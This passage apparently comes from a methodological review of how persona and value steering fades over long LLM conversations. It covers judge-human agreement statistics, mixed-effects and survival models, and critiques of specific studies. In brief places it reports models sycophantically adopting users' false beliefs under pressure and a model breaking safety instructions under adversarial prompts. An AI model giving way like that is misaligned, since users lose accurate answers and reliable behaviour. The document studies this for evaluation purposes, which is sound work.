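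*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found that questionnaire scores differed from behaviour by an average of 22.7 percentage points, and that behaviour also changed depending on whether a model was making its own decision, giving advice or carrying out a task. In the family example, a questionnaire about values might therefore predict the model's advice on the job offer but not how it words the acceptance letter, or the reverse.

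For a value profile, a questionnaire is therefore most informative when the model answers incorrectly. A model that fails to report at turn 10 that this user puts duty to parents first probably no longer retains the profile, but one that answers correctly may still have stopped following the profile in its advice.

Testers can separate these cases by making two copies of the conversation at turn 10. In one they ask the model what matters most to the user, and in the other they ask it for advice on the next decision. If the model answers "your duty to your parents" in the first copy but in the second recommends leaving before anyone can cover the shop, it still has the profile available but isn't using it. Kruthof's results suggest that a reminder would help some models in this state and have almost no effect on others. Only the advice in the second copy should count toward the adherence score.

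## Agreement between automated scores and human raters

Whether a reply reflects a user's value, such as putting duty to parents first, is a matter of human judgement, so researchers check automated scores by having people rate some of the same replies. They usually report one figure for agreement across all of these replies. That figure can be high even when the automated scores give a badly wrong estimate of how much the model's adherence to that value declines over the conversation.

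### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose people and two judge models score the same 200 replies from the family example, 100 from turn 1 and 100 from turn 10.

| Scored by | Passes at turn 1 | Passes at turn 10 | Decline | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 60 | 30 points | | |
| Judge A | 90 | 78 | 12 points | 91% | 0.73 |
| Judge B | 89 | 61 | 28 points | 91% | 0.76 |

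Each judge disagrees with the human raters on 18 replies. Judge B makes half of its errors at turn 1 and half at turn 10, and its wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancel out. Judge A makes no errors at turn 1, but at turn 10 it passes 18 replies that the raters failed. Judge A therefore detects less than half of the true decline, although its agreement figures are about as good as judge B's.

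Percentage agreement is the share of replies that get the same verdict from both sides. It is easy to score well on when most replies pass. A judge that passed all 200 replies without reading them would agree with people 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the human raters and the judge would agree if each kept its overall pass rate but assigned the passes at random. People pass 75% of the replies and judge A passes 84%. By chance, both would pass 63% (0.75 × 0.84) and both would fail 4% (0.25 × 0.16), so chance agreement is 67%. Kappa is then (0.91 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) = 0.73. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. For scores on a scale, a weighted version of kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

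Neither statistic uses the turn number, so neither can distinguish a judge whose errors all come late in the conversation from one whose errors are spread throughout. The simplest remedy is to calculate agreement separately for each turn. Judge A's agreement would then be 100% at turn 1 and 82% at turn 10.

### Rank correlation and the intraclass correlation

Rank correlation measures whether two raters put the same items in the same order, regardless of how high or low their scores are. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Kamoi and colleagues had five people and the model o4-mini look for ten kinds of behaviour in 36 conversations. For unclear statements, the model's counts per conversation had a rank correlation of 0.67 with people's, but the model flagged 42 turns in total, while people flagged 9.8 on average. For interruptions, the correlation was also 0.67, but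 the model flagged 12 turns, while people flagged 33.4 on average.

Rank correlation with human raters can miss judge errors that distort a persistence test. If a judge scores earlier replies accurately but every reply at turn 10 half a point too low, the rank correlation at turn 10 is unchanged, but the estimated decline is half a point too large.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, applies to numerical scores. One common version is:

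- ICC = variance between the texts / (variance between the texts + variance due to the raters)

The variance due to the raters includes both constant differences in strictness and random disagreement. An ICC of 1 means that all raters gave each text the same score. The ICC also depends on how much the texts differ, so it can vary even when the raters are equally accurate. If the raters' variance is 12, the ICC is 0.83 when the variance between texts is 60, but 0.69 when it is 27.

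### What the persistence studies checked

Luz de Araujo and colleagues used Selene Mini, a small model trained as a judge, to score replies from models playing fictional characters. One author rated 250 items by hand, 50 of each kind. They report an overall kappa of 0.65, which combines very different results.

| What the judge scored | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reply was a refusal | 98% | 0.96 |
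| Which answer to a question about the character was better | 72% | 0.44 |
| Which answer to a general instruction was better | 58% | 0.12 |
| Fidelity to the character in the dialogue, from 1 to 5 | 64% | Not given |
| Personality traits, from 1 to 5 | 62% | Not given |

The researchers attribute the 0.12 to the many cases where both answers were equally good or equally bad, but the rater had to choose one. The row most relevant to persistence is fidelity to the character, where the judge and the author were within one point of each other 94% of the time. However, two raters choosing at random from a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time, and more often if most scores were near one end.

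The published figures don't separate early rounds from late ones. Even if they did, with 25 early and 25 late ratings, the difference in exact agreement would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. There was also only one human rater, so we can't tell how much of that rater's disagreement with the automated scores another person would have shared.

*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about this judge, Selene Mini. It ranked a fitting example of a personality above an unfitting one 85% of the time on an easier set of examples and 63% of the time on a harder set. Guessing would give 50%. If fading makes late replies harder to classify, the judge will be least accurate on the replies needed to measure the decline.

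Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had stronger human evidence, but for a different task. Five psychologists rated 20 descriptions of a workday without knowing which ADHD persona the model had been given. The ICC was 0.92 among the psychologists and 0.95 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.99) between their average rating and that of the three language-model raters.

If the two averages had differed only at random, the interval for 20 texts would have been roughly 0.88 to 0.98. The actual lower bound is much lower, which suggests that one group gave consistently higher scores. A constant difference wouldn't affect drift, but we can't tell from these data whether it would have stayed constant during a conversation, because all 20 texts came from the single-turn experiment.

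The sample was also easy to rate. It had six texts each for high, moderate and low symptoms and two with no persona, so the texts differed widely. All of them came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the two models whose high-symptom persona faded least in the long conversations. The check supports using language models to distinguish strong symptoms from weak ones in a short text, but it only weakly supports the observed fall of 3.5 points between turn 6 and turn 18.

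*ToolTurns* shows that a judge can agree well with people overall and still leave it unclear whether a drop in scores reflects worse performance. The paper tests agents that use software tools and doesn't involve steering. Its judge agreed with people about task success at a kappa of 0.68, and all nine agents scored lower on the two follow-up requests than on the first. But the judge was given only the evidence gathered for the current request, so a correct answer that reused an earlier result could look unsupported. The paper acknowledges that nobody has measured how much this contributed to the lower scores.

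### Why the model raters agreed less at later turns

In the long conversations, the ICC among Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' three model raters fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.75 at turn 12 and 0.69 at turn 18. Late conversations may have been harder to judge because the symptoms were mixed or faint and the raters interpreted them differently. Another possibility is that the conversations had become more alike. As the high and moderate personas faded, their scores moved closer to those of the other two groups, which lowers the ICC even if the raters are as accurate as before.

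The published means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of each effect. The variance of the observer scores fell from about 63 at turn 6 to about 45 at turn 18. If the raters' own variance hadn't changed, this would have lowered the ICC to about 0.78. By this estimate, the narrower spread explains a little over a third of the fall in the ICC, and the raters' variance must have grown by about half to explain the rest. This split is uncertain because the intervals around the ICCs are wide (0.51 to 0.92 at turn 6 and 0.32 to 0.84 at turn 18).

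These ICCs are for a single rater, but the study averaged the scores of three. By the standard formula for averages, the reliability of the combined score fell only from about 0.94 to 0.87. Random disagreement of this size would mostly average out over more than a thousand conversations.

A shift that all the raters share is more serious, because measuring their agreement would not reveal it. If all three models scored the same behaviour more strictly as the text got longer, the scores would fall but the ICC would stay high. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge that consistent ratings may come from shared biases, which is why they consulted the psychologists. Only human ratings of late conversations could rule out such a shift.

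### Where judges and people disagree

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider working out who is speaking necessary for judging role-play, and *PersonaEval* tests whether models can do it. A model reads a line from a known character and the reply, then chooses who replied from four or five candidates with written profiles. The dialogues come from novels, screenplays and educational videos. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, while twenty students averaged 90.8%.

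The two figures come from different sets of questions. The students answered 50 that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had confidently got wrong. The researchers argue that this makes the comparison conservative, since people did well even on questions that a strong model got wrong. But a question that is hard for a model may be easy for people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The test also excludes easy dialogues. It kept about 28,600 of more than 110,000 after removing very short replies and cases where the model Qwen-max was more than 50% confident in the right answer. A few questions also look faulty. One of the printed examples offers "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as separate candidates, and another marks Tywin Lannister as correct while its explanation supports Tyrion.

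A turn-level judge already knows who wrote the reply, so it may score replies well even if it is bad at identifying speakers. The type of error models make is more relevant. Based on individual cases, *PersonaEval* suggests that models may rely on how a character talks, while people consider what the speaker is trying to achieve. A judge that does this might pass a reply to the user with the family shop because it sounds dutiful, even though it advises leaving. Models trained to reason before answering did better on the test, while two models fine-tuned for role-play did worse than the versions they were built from. No later results on *PersonaEval* seem to have been published, though a wider search might find some. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap between models and people may be smaller for current models.

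In Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht's *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026), a small model played a client for trainee counsellors to practise with. Three people and an early-2024 version of GPT-4, acting as the judge, rated 164 of the client's replies. GPT-4's error depended on who the client was talking to.

| Rater | Coherent with the conversation | Consistent with the client's persona |
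|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.5% | 65.9% |
| Person 1 | 85.4% | 87.8% |
| Person 2 | 95.1% | 90.2% |
| Person 3 | 88.4% | 80.5% |

More than half of the client replies that GPT-4 rated incoherent followed counsellor messages that the researchers had made rude, unethical, off-topic or otherwise strange. In most of these cases, GPT-4 criticised the counsellor in its explanation and ignored the client's reply. In an earlier study without such messages, GPT-4 and the human raters both rated over 89% of replies coherent.

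Newer judges may be better at telling the two speakers apart, but a persistence test could easily trigger the same error. If a simulated user becomes more upset or insistent over ten turns, a judge that reacts to the user's tone will lower its scores even when the target's advice is as good as before. Testers can check for this by having the judge score the same reply after messages that differ only in tone.

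Automated judges also do worse where people disagree. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) presents UPHELD, a collection of dialogues by professional scriptwriters. At each turn, models wrote a possible next message, and five people compared it with the scriptwriter's own. Agreement among the raters was modest (average kappa 0.33).

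A judge using a five-point scale matched the most common human score 34% of the time when only two of the five people had chosen it, 38% when three or four had, and 63% when all five had. For a judge that answered yes or no, the match rate rose from 76% to 93% as agreement among the people increased. The figures for full agreement may overstate how well the judges match people, because people agreed most about control messages that were either random or close paraphrases of the original.

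A judge's errors could cluster in late turns because replies may become more ambiguous as the steering fades. The first reply after an instruction usually follows it plainly, so it is easy for both people and automated judges to score. A later reply may suggest covering the shop for a month and then moving. People would disagree about whether that follows the instruction, and the judge would be more likely to score it wrongly. A validation sample made up of clear passes and clear failures would miss these errors.

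### Who should rate a user's values

The best choice of human rater depends on the claim being tested. The psychologists were a good choice for ADHD symptoms because their profession has an established rating scale. Similarly, an expert on Schwartz's theory could say whether a text expresses security or self-direction. But no profession has a standard for how much weight a particular person should give to their duty to their parents when considering a job in another city.

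People who don't know a user can largely agree on how much the user's circumstances should matter, provided the written profile is clear enough. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), two annotators read 100 scenarios and decided whether each piece of information about a user should be ignored, should support the reply or should dominate it. Their weighted kappa was 0.71. After they settled their differences, 86.3% of their decisions matched the benchmark's. Their agreement may partly come from shared common sense, though, and a user with unusual values could still object to the result.

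The user can notice what the profile leaves out. For example, they might put their parents first in money matters but not in deciding where to live. However, they may prefer a reply because it is kind or useful rather than because it fits their values, and a long conversation may have changed their mind. Agreement between raters also can't be calculated, because there is only one user.

The user can reduce some of these problems by rating the replies a few days later, in random order, and judging separately whether each reply follows the profile and whether it is how they would want to be advised. Rating about 30 of the replies twice would show how consistent the user is, which limits how closely any judge could be expected to match them.

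Ratings from at least two strangers who don't know the study's hypothesis are enough to support a claim that a model keeps to a written profile, but a claim that it keeps to the user's values also needs ratings from the user. If the strangers pass the late replies and the user fails them, the model may still be following the profile, and the later questions probably raised something the profile didn't cover.

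### Testing the decline itself

To validate a persistence result, people and the judge need to score the same conversations at both ends. The quantity to check is the error in the drift:

- Drift error = (judge's change from turn 1 to turn 10) − (people's change from turn 1 to turn 10)

For judge A in the invented table, this error is −12 − (−30) = 18 points, which is large despite a kappa of 0.73. For judge B it is 2 points. If the human-rated conversations are a random sample, researchers can subtract the error from the judge's estimate for the whole set. Judge A's estimate of −12 points then becomes −30.

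Researchers should choose the conversations at random and give raters the same information as the judge, with the replies shuffled and the turn numbers and steering labels hidden. Two people should rate each reply independently, and researchers should report the raters' agreement at each turn. If agreement is much lower at turn 10 than at earlier turns, the average human score is also a less certain standard there.

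If the judges are as accurate as those in the table, 100 conversations would be enough to estimate the drift error to within about 8 percentage points. That takes 200 replies and 400 human ratings. Checking the change in the steering effect also requires the unsteered runs, which doubles the work and widens the margin to about 12 points. Confirming a reported decline of 10 points with human ratings would therefore take several hundred conversations.

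Branch probes allow a more direct comparison because the target answers the same question at turn 1 and turn 10. Raters can see both replies side by side, in random order, and choose the one that fits the profile better. If the steering has faded, both the raters and the judge should choose the earlier reply more often. They need to make the same comparison for the unsteered runs.

People may find it easier to compare replies than to score each one separately. Rudolph and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but allows more than two raters. When raters scored single replies, alpha was 0.46 for coherence and 0.28 for persona consistency. It was 0.60 when three people sorted several models' replies to the same message, but those models differed considerably in quality, which would also raise agreement. A pilot with real pairs from turns 1 and 10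 would show whether the advantage holds when both replies come from the same model and differ only slightly.

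## Estimating decline from many conversations

A hundred conversations of ten turns each give 1,000 scores. If researchers treat these as 1,000 independent measurements, their estimate of the decline will look much more certain than it is. Researchers who look only at the average may also mistake sudden failures for a gradual decline.

### Why 50 turns are not 50 observations

Replies in one conversation share a scenario and a user, and each reply becomes part of the context for the next, so their scores tend to be similar. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour by chatbots, a simulated user continued 270 conversations for three more turns. A model that broke a requirement in its first reply was more likely to break it in later ones. The same judge scored the first and later replies, so biases in its scoring may explain part of the link.

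A standard formula shows how much this matters for an average:

- Effective number of observations = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of turns and ρ is the correlation between two scores from the same conversation. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues report variances for their observers' ratings that imply a ρ of about 0.45 when the persona, model and prompt stay the same. At that correlation, 50 turns from one conversation count as about two independent observations. Scores for single replies are probably less correlated, because those observers reread all the earlier turns for each rating. Even at a ρ of 0.10, 50 turns would count as only about eight independent observations.

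An estimate of decline avoids part of this problem. If one conversation scores higher than another throughout, subtracting the first turn's score from the last turn's removes that difference. But steering also fades faster in some conversations than in others, so a precise estimate of the decline over fifty turns of one conversation may be a poor guide to the decline in another.

### A model with a term for fading

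A mixed-effects model separates what all conversations have in common from what varies between them. A simple one for a persistence test is:

- A = b₀ + b₁(t − 1) + b₂S + b₃S(t − 1) + u + e

A is the adherence of one reply at turn t, and S is 1 in a steered run and 0 in an unsteered one. The other terms are:

- b₀, the unsteered model's adherence at the first turn
- b₁, the change in that baseline per turn
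- b₂, the steering effect at the first turn
- b₃, the change in the steering effect per turn, called the interaction between turn and steering
- u, how far one conversation lies above or below the average throughout
- e, the variation left over in each reply

A persistence test is mainly meant to estimate b₃. In the invented family shop example, b₂ is 0.62 and b₃ is about −0.036, so the steering effect falls to 0.30 after nine more turns.

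Leaving out the interaction between persona and turn can hide the fading. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used a single turn term for all four personas. It explained only 1.3% of the variance in observer ratings, which they interpreted as a sign of stability. But ratings of the high and moderate personas fell while ratings of the other two rose slightly, and a shared term can't represent changes in opposite directions.

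The model above also needs a separate slope for each conversation. Without one, it assumes that steering fades equally fast in all of them, and the standard error of b₃ comes out too small.

Scenarios, simulated users and judges also vary, and each can affect how fast scores decline as well as how high they are overall. The statistical model therefore needs a term for each, plus that term's interaction with turn number. With only two user simulators, researchers can't estimate how much simulators differ in general, so it is better to report the decline separately for each.

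The number of scenarios can matter more than the number of conversations. Suppose net drift has a standard deviation of 0.20 between conversations in the same scenario, and the scenario averages have a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Conversations | Scenarios | Standard error of average net drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.224 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.053 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.046 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.032 |

Spreading 50 conversations over 50 scenarios improves the estimate of decline more than running 500 conversations in the same five scenarios. Liscio and colleagues' results each came from 25 conversations in five scenarios, so they are less certain than if each conversation had used a different scenario.

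With the same invented figures and a new scenario for every conversation, a test needs about 80 steered and 80 unsteered conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 in net drift. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 315 of each. Using the same scenarios in both conditions reduces these numbers, and realistic standard deviations can be estimated from a small pilot.

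Ranking models takes fewer conversations than scoring each one accurately. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how long ten models could follow changing format and style rules. Scores from 30 of its 150 dialogues correlated at 0.98 with scores from all 150, partly because the full set included those 30. But GPT-5's average share of successful turns was 71.2% in the smaller sample and 66.4% in the full set, a difference that would matter when estimating decline.

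Simpler methods can also account for the dependence between turns. Researchers can reduce each conversation to one number, its net drift, and analyse those numbers. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did something similar, using the gap between the last and first rounds as the outcome and grouping the results by persona and model family. Researchers can also resample whole groups of results. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), which studies how remembered facts about a user change a model's reasoning, resampled questions at random 10,000 times, keeping all the results for each question together. A persistence test could do the same with scenarios, although five would be too few for a reliable interval.

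### Sudden failures behind a smooth average

Suppose that in each of ten conversations, the model follows the value profile perfectly until it fails, and then never recovers. It fails at turn 1 in the first conversation, at turn 2 in the second, and so on up to turn 10.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 5 | Turn 9 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average adherence | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
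| Risk of failing now, if still passing | 10% | 11% | 17% | 50% | 100% |

The average falls in a straight line by 0.10 per turn. A mixed-effects model would fit it well, but no single conversation declines that way. Ten conversations that all weakened slowly could produce the same line. The user with the family shop would then get slightly worse advice each turn, whereas with sudden failures they would get good advice until it stopped putting the parents first.

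Plotting each conversation separately shows whether the conversations fail suddenly or weaken slowly. At turn 5, half of the suddenly failing conversations score 1 and half score 0, while the slowly weakening ones all score 0.5. This requires graded scores, because pass-or-fail verdicts make any change look sudden.

Limited evidence suggests that a model can stop following instructions suddenly rather than gradually. A small exploratory report analysed 26 dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B, of which 14 tested a rule against contractions such as "don't" and 12 tested safety instructions. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, and in 20 of these the change was sharp, most often around turn 10. The model failed all 12 safety dialogues under adversarial prompts, so the timing may partly reflect when the prompts became hard to resist. The contraction rule also leaves little room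 for gradual change, because a reply either contains a contraction or doesn't.

### Time to first failure

If failures are sudden, researchers can estimate when they happen instead of fitting a line to the scores. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse, does this with two quantities:

- Hazard h(t) = the share of conversations still passing before turn t that fail at turn t
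- Survival S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Some conversations reach the last turn without a failure. Survival analysis treats them as censored, meaning that the failure time is unknown but later than the end of the test. It does the same with conversations that a simulated user ends early, but this is valid only if users don't tend to leave when a failure is near.

The hazard can change how we interpret a curve. In the table above, the average falls steadily while the hazard rises from 10% to 100%. If the hazard were instead 10% at every turn, survival would fall by 9 points between turns 1 and 2 but by only 4 between turns 9 and 10. The curve would seem to level off even though the risk to each surviving conversation stayed the same.

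Several recent studies apply survival analysis or related measures to language models. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user argue for a false belief for up to 25 turns. The study did not steer the target models, which only had to keep to the facts. A conversation collapsed when the model stated the false belief as its own view. For each block of turns, the table shows the share of conversations that collapsed during the block, out of those that had not collapsed before it. It uses the study's published collapse rates for 100 questions per model.

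| Model | Turns 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 | Collapsed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% | 97% |

The first block includes two to eight conversations per model in which the first reply did not give the correct fact. DeepSeek and Gemini would have looked equally robust in a five-turn test, but by turn 10 Gemini had collapsed in 93% of conversations and DeepSeek in 76%. After turn 10 the risk was lower for every model, but this may be only because the questions on which a model gives way easily had already dropped out. The later figures also rest on few conversations, with only seven for Gemini after turn 10.

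Tang and colleagues also report an average collapse turn, counting conversations that never collapse as if they had collapsed at the turn limit. For GPT-5.6 Terra, this average is 4.6 with a limit of five turns and 14.7 with a limit of 25. Such averages are comparable only between tests with the same limit.

The risk of failure follows different patterns over time in different models. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran 84,540 episodes in which a model could take one marshmallow at any of 20 steps or wait for two. Some models, mostly older or small ones, had a low, nearly constant risk of taking the single marshmallow. Others failed mainly at the start, and in a third group the risk peaked once early and again late.

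In a regression on the hazard of taking the marshmallow, a child persona multiplied the odds of taking it at a given step by 8.65 compared with an adult persona. But a model playing a child may be staying in character when it gives in, so this measures self-restraint, not adherence to the persona. A persistence test has to define failure as a departure from the behavior the steering was meant to produce.

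Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, analysed 36,951 turns from conversations in which nine unsteered models faced up to eight challenges to a correct answer. A large change in meaning from one user message to the next was associated with a much higher risk of failure. A larger total change up to that point seemed to protect the model, which they interpret as adaptation. However, some of their statistical models use one summary of the changes for each conversation, and longer conversations have more time to accumulate changes. The larger total may therefore result from the conversation lasting longer rather than cause it.

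Errors by the judge are a serious problem for this method, because one wrong verdict ends the count. GPT-oss-120B, the judge in *SEQUOR*, failed 11.7% of replies written to obey a rule. If those errors were independent, a model that obeyed the rule in every turn would still appear to fail at least once in 71% of ten-turn conversations. Counting a failure only when the judge fails two replies in a row would reduce this to 11%, but would miss single slips.

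Researchers can also check whether the result depends on the threshold for failure. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) presents a safety training method for models that handle images and text. It defines failure as the first reply to score below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. The trained model kept its advantage over the untrained one when the researchers changed that threshold.

### Recovery after a failure

Time to first failure does not distinguish a model that slips once from one that abandons the profile for good. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) therefore reports, over five turns, both the turn at which a model first changes its position and how often it changes sides. One of its tests assigns the model a side in a debate, a simple form of steering. *FIGS* (2026) argues that a single label per reply misses a model that gradually accommodates the user without changing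 sides. Scoring each reply on a scale would detect some of this accommodation.

Recovery can also be measured as the share of turns right after a failure that succeed. Jia and colleagues calculated this rate for each dialogue and averaged the results. GPT-5 had the highest rate at 29%, although it satisfied every rule in 73% of all its turns. Part of this gap comes from the design, because each dialogue ended after three failures in a row and so included at least two failed chances to recover. The rules also changed during the dialogue, and a turn after a failure may have been harder than average.

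Interpreting the recovery rate in a persistence test also requires the unsteered baseline. If an unsteered model passes 30% of the time in the family example, a steered model that passes at the same rate after a slip may no longer be affected by the steering.

Tang and colleagues found that a weaker reply did not reliably predict a later collapse, and that the more resistant models were also more likely to recover after a partial concession. They would have missed this if they had stopped the test at the first weak reply.

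### A decline that continued for 28 messages

Leins and colleagues provide one of the most detailed measurements of fading so far. They steered four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with a prompt describing a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms. The student talked to a friend about school for 14 turns (28 messages, 14 from each side). They tested six conditions and ran each combination of model, symptom level and condition 25 times, for a total of 1,200 conversations.

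Four judge models rated each four-message segment on its own, using a scale from 0 to 54, without seeing the persona prompt. Without any correction, the average rating fell from 27.5 in the first segment to 7.6 in the seventh, a drop of 37% of the scale. In Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' study, the strong persona lost only 10%, perhaps partly because the observers rated the whole conversation so far.

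A straight line fitted the decline poorly, so Leins and colleagues used two slopes:

- Score = b₀ + b₁ × early + b₂ × late + terms for the model, persona and conversation

"Early" is 0 in the first segment and 1 from the second on. "Late" is 0 in the first two segments, then counts up from 1 to 5. They put the bend at the second segment because their corrections could affect the scores only after that. The late slope was −2.39 points per segment, which accounts for about 12 of the 20 points lost. The other 8 were lost between the first two segments.

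The other five conditions added corrections, either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its first value. One correction was a two-sentence reminder, and another repeated the whole persona. For a third, a separate model compared each symptom's ratings with those from the first segment and wrote an instruction for the current situation, such as to show more restlessness.

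| Correction | First segment | Last segment | Reduction in late slope | Reduction in total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | | |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% | 20% |
| Short reminder, when the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% | 20% |
| Whole persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% | 34% |
| Whole persona, when the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% | 33% |
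| Targeted instruction, when the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% | 61% |

The 87% reduction applies only to the later decline. The total decline was only 61% smaller, because much of it came before any correction. Waiting for the score to move before correcting had no clear advantage over correcting on a fixed schedule.

The late slope also averages over rises and falls. When the researchers repeated the whole persona on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points from one segment to the next if a correction came between them, and fell by 5.2 if none did. The second figure includes the steep early drop, which exaggerates the contrast. The model saw each correction for only one reply, which was one of the two scored in the next segment. On the fixed schedule, the final segment came right after a correction, so its score partly measures how well the model follows a fresh instruction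 rather than how long the effect lasts.

A further problem with the targeted instructions is that the study used the same judges' scores to trigger the correction, tell the other model which symptoms to strengthen, and measure whether the correction had worked. Leins and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have improved the questionnaire score more than the portrayal of the persona. A fairer test would use one set of judges to trigger corrections and a different set, with a different rubric, to score the results.

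The study had no unsteered runs, so it can't be used to calculate persistence as a share of the original steering effect. But Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' near-zero ratings of models without a persona suggest that the unsteered baseline would be low.

### Why another study found levelling off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that drift settles at a stable level. They measured something different. At each turn they gave a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation and compared the probabilities the two assigned to possible next words. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

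- D = the sum over possible words of q × log(q / p)

Here q is the test model's probability for a word and p is the reference model's. D is 0 when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities move further apart.

A stable D doesn't show that either model kept to its instructions, because the distance between them stays the same if both drift in the same way. D can also be large from the first turn just because the two models prefer different wording. Leins and colleagues instead compared each conversation with its own first segment.

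The tasks also differ. In one, three older models, the largest being Llama-3.1-70B, rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules while the user made conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. In the other, the models played customers in τ-bench, where the agent's questions keep bringing the conversation back to the customer's goal. Leins and colleagues suggest that such reminders may explain part of the difference, because the friend in their conversations never restated the persona.

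Dongre and colleagues also argue that a restoring force pulls the divergence back to its stable level. They fitted this equation to the changes from one turn to the next:

- Change in D = a + b × current D

The stable level is then −a/b, and they take a negative b as evidence of the force. But b was close to −1 in four of their six fits and below −1 in the other two. When b is −1, the next value doesn't depend on the current one. Random variation around a constant average would produce the same result, because after an unusually high value, the next one tends to be lower. The data are consistent with a stable level over eight turns but don't show that anything pulls the model back to it.

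Reminders usually reduced the divergence. In the τ-bench conversations, it fell by 6% to 12%, and a judge gave the simulated customers higher scores for keeping to their profiles and goals. In the rewriting task, however, the estimated stable level of divergence for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders.

The decline in Leins and colleagues' study would also have to level off eventually, because the scale stops at zero and a score of 7.6 falling by 2.39 points per segment would get there in just over three more segments. A flat curve can therefore mean either that the steering effect has held at a lower level or that it is gone, and only comparison with an unsteered baseline can show which.

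## Effects of conversation length and topic

A persistence curve usually plots adherence against turn number, but other things also change as the conversation continues. By turn 10 the conversation contains more text, the user has probably changed the subject, and the target model may have more rules to follow. If the steering came only at the start, it is also further back in the conversation. Any of these changes could lower adherence, so researchers need to test them separately.

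### Separating five kinds of length

The effect of more turns is easy to confuse with the effect of more rules to follow. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) tested four open-weight models on puzzles such as seating plans. Each turn added one to three constraints, and the answer had to satisfy all the constraints given so far. GPT-oss-120B's accuracy fell from 93% at the first turn to 40% at the tenth.

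Having more constraints to meet could explain most of the fall, though Kawada describes most of the errors that remain after correction as forgetting. If the model met each turn's new constraints 93% of the time, however old they were and independently of the others, it would meet all ten turns' constraints 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰). The calculation is rough because the constraints in a puzzle interact.

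Replayed histories can do this. In the family shop example, every history could end with the question "Should I take the job?" The earlier exchanges should be neutral, such as questions about moving costs, because replies that put the parents first would act as reminders.

| What varies | How to vary it | What stays about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Make the earlier replies 50 or 300 words long | Turns, user's messages |
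| Turns | Spread the same text over 5 exchanges or 20 | Amount of text |
| Rules in force | Give the profile alone or with two format rules | Turns, text |
| Changes of subject | Group the exchanges by subject or alternate them | Turns, text |
| Distance from the steering | Put the profile before the first exchange or before the last | Turns, text, subjects |

Comparing each change with one reference conversation takes six versions, or up to twelve with unsteered baselines. This design misses combined effects, such as when a change of subject matters only if several rules are in force. It also doesn't measure the effect of the target's own slips, so researchers still need runs in which the target writes every reply.

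### Fifty turns with one rule or several

*SEQUOR* separates some of these kinds of length. It has 200 scripted sequences of 50 questions, each following an invented person through daily activities. Each sequence appears with the same questions under seven schedules of rules, which makes 1,400 conversations. The 11 tested models wrote all their own replies. The rules concern form and style rather than values.

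The table shows how far accuracy fell between turn 1 and turn 50. The paper gives these figures as percentages, apparently meaning percentage points.

| Rules | Average of 11 models | Best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One from the first turn | 26 | About 11 |
| Three from the first turn | 38 | 25 |
| One at first, then two more added | 63 | 40 |
| Added and replaced at random | 27 | 9 |

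The falls of 11%, 40% and 9% in the paper's abstract are those of the best model, not the average. The abstract also attributes the 40% fall to following several rules at once, but Gemini lost 40 points when rules were added over time and 25 when it had three from the start. The introduction mixes figures from the two columns, giving 11% for one rule and 38% for three. The averages better summarize how these models behaved, but ten of the 11 models are open-weight, and some of those are small.

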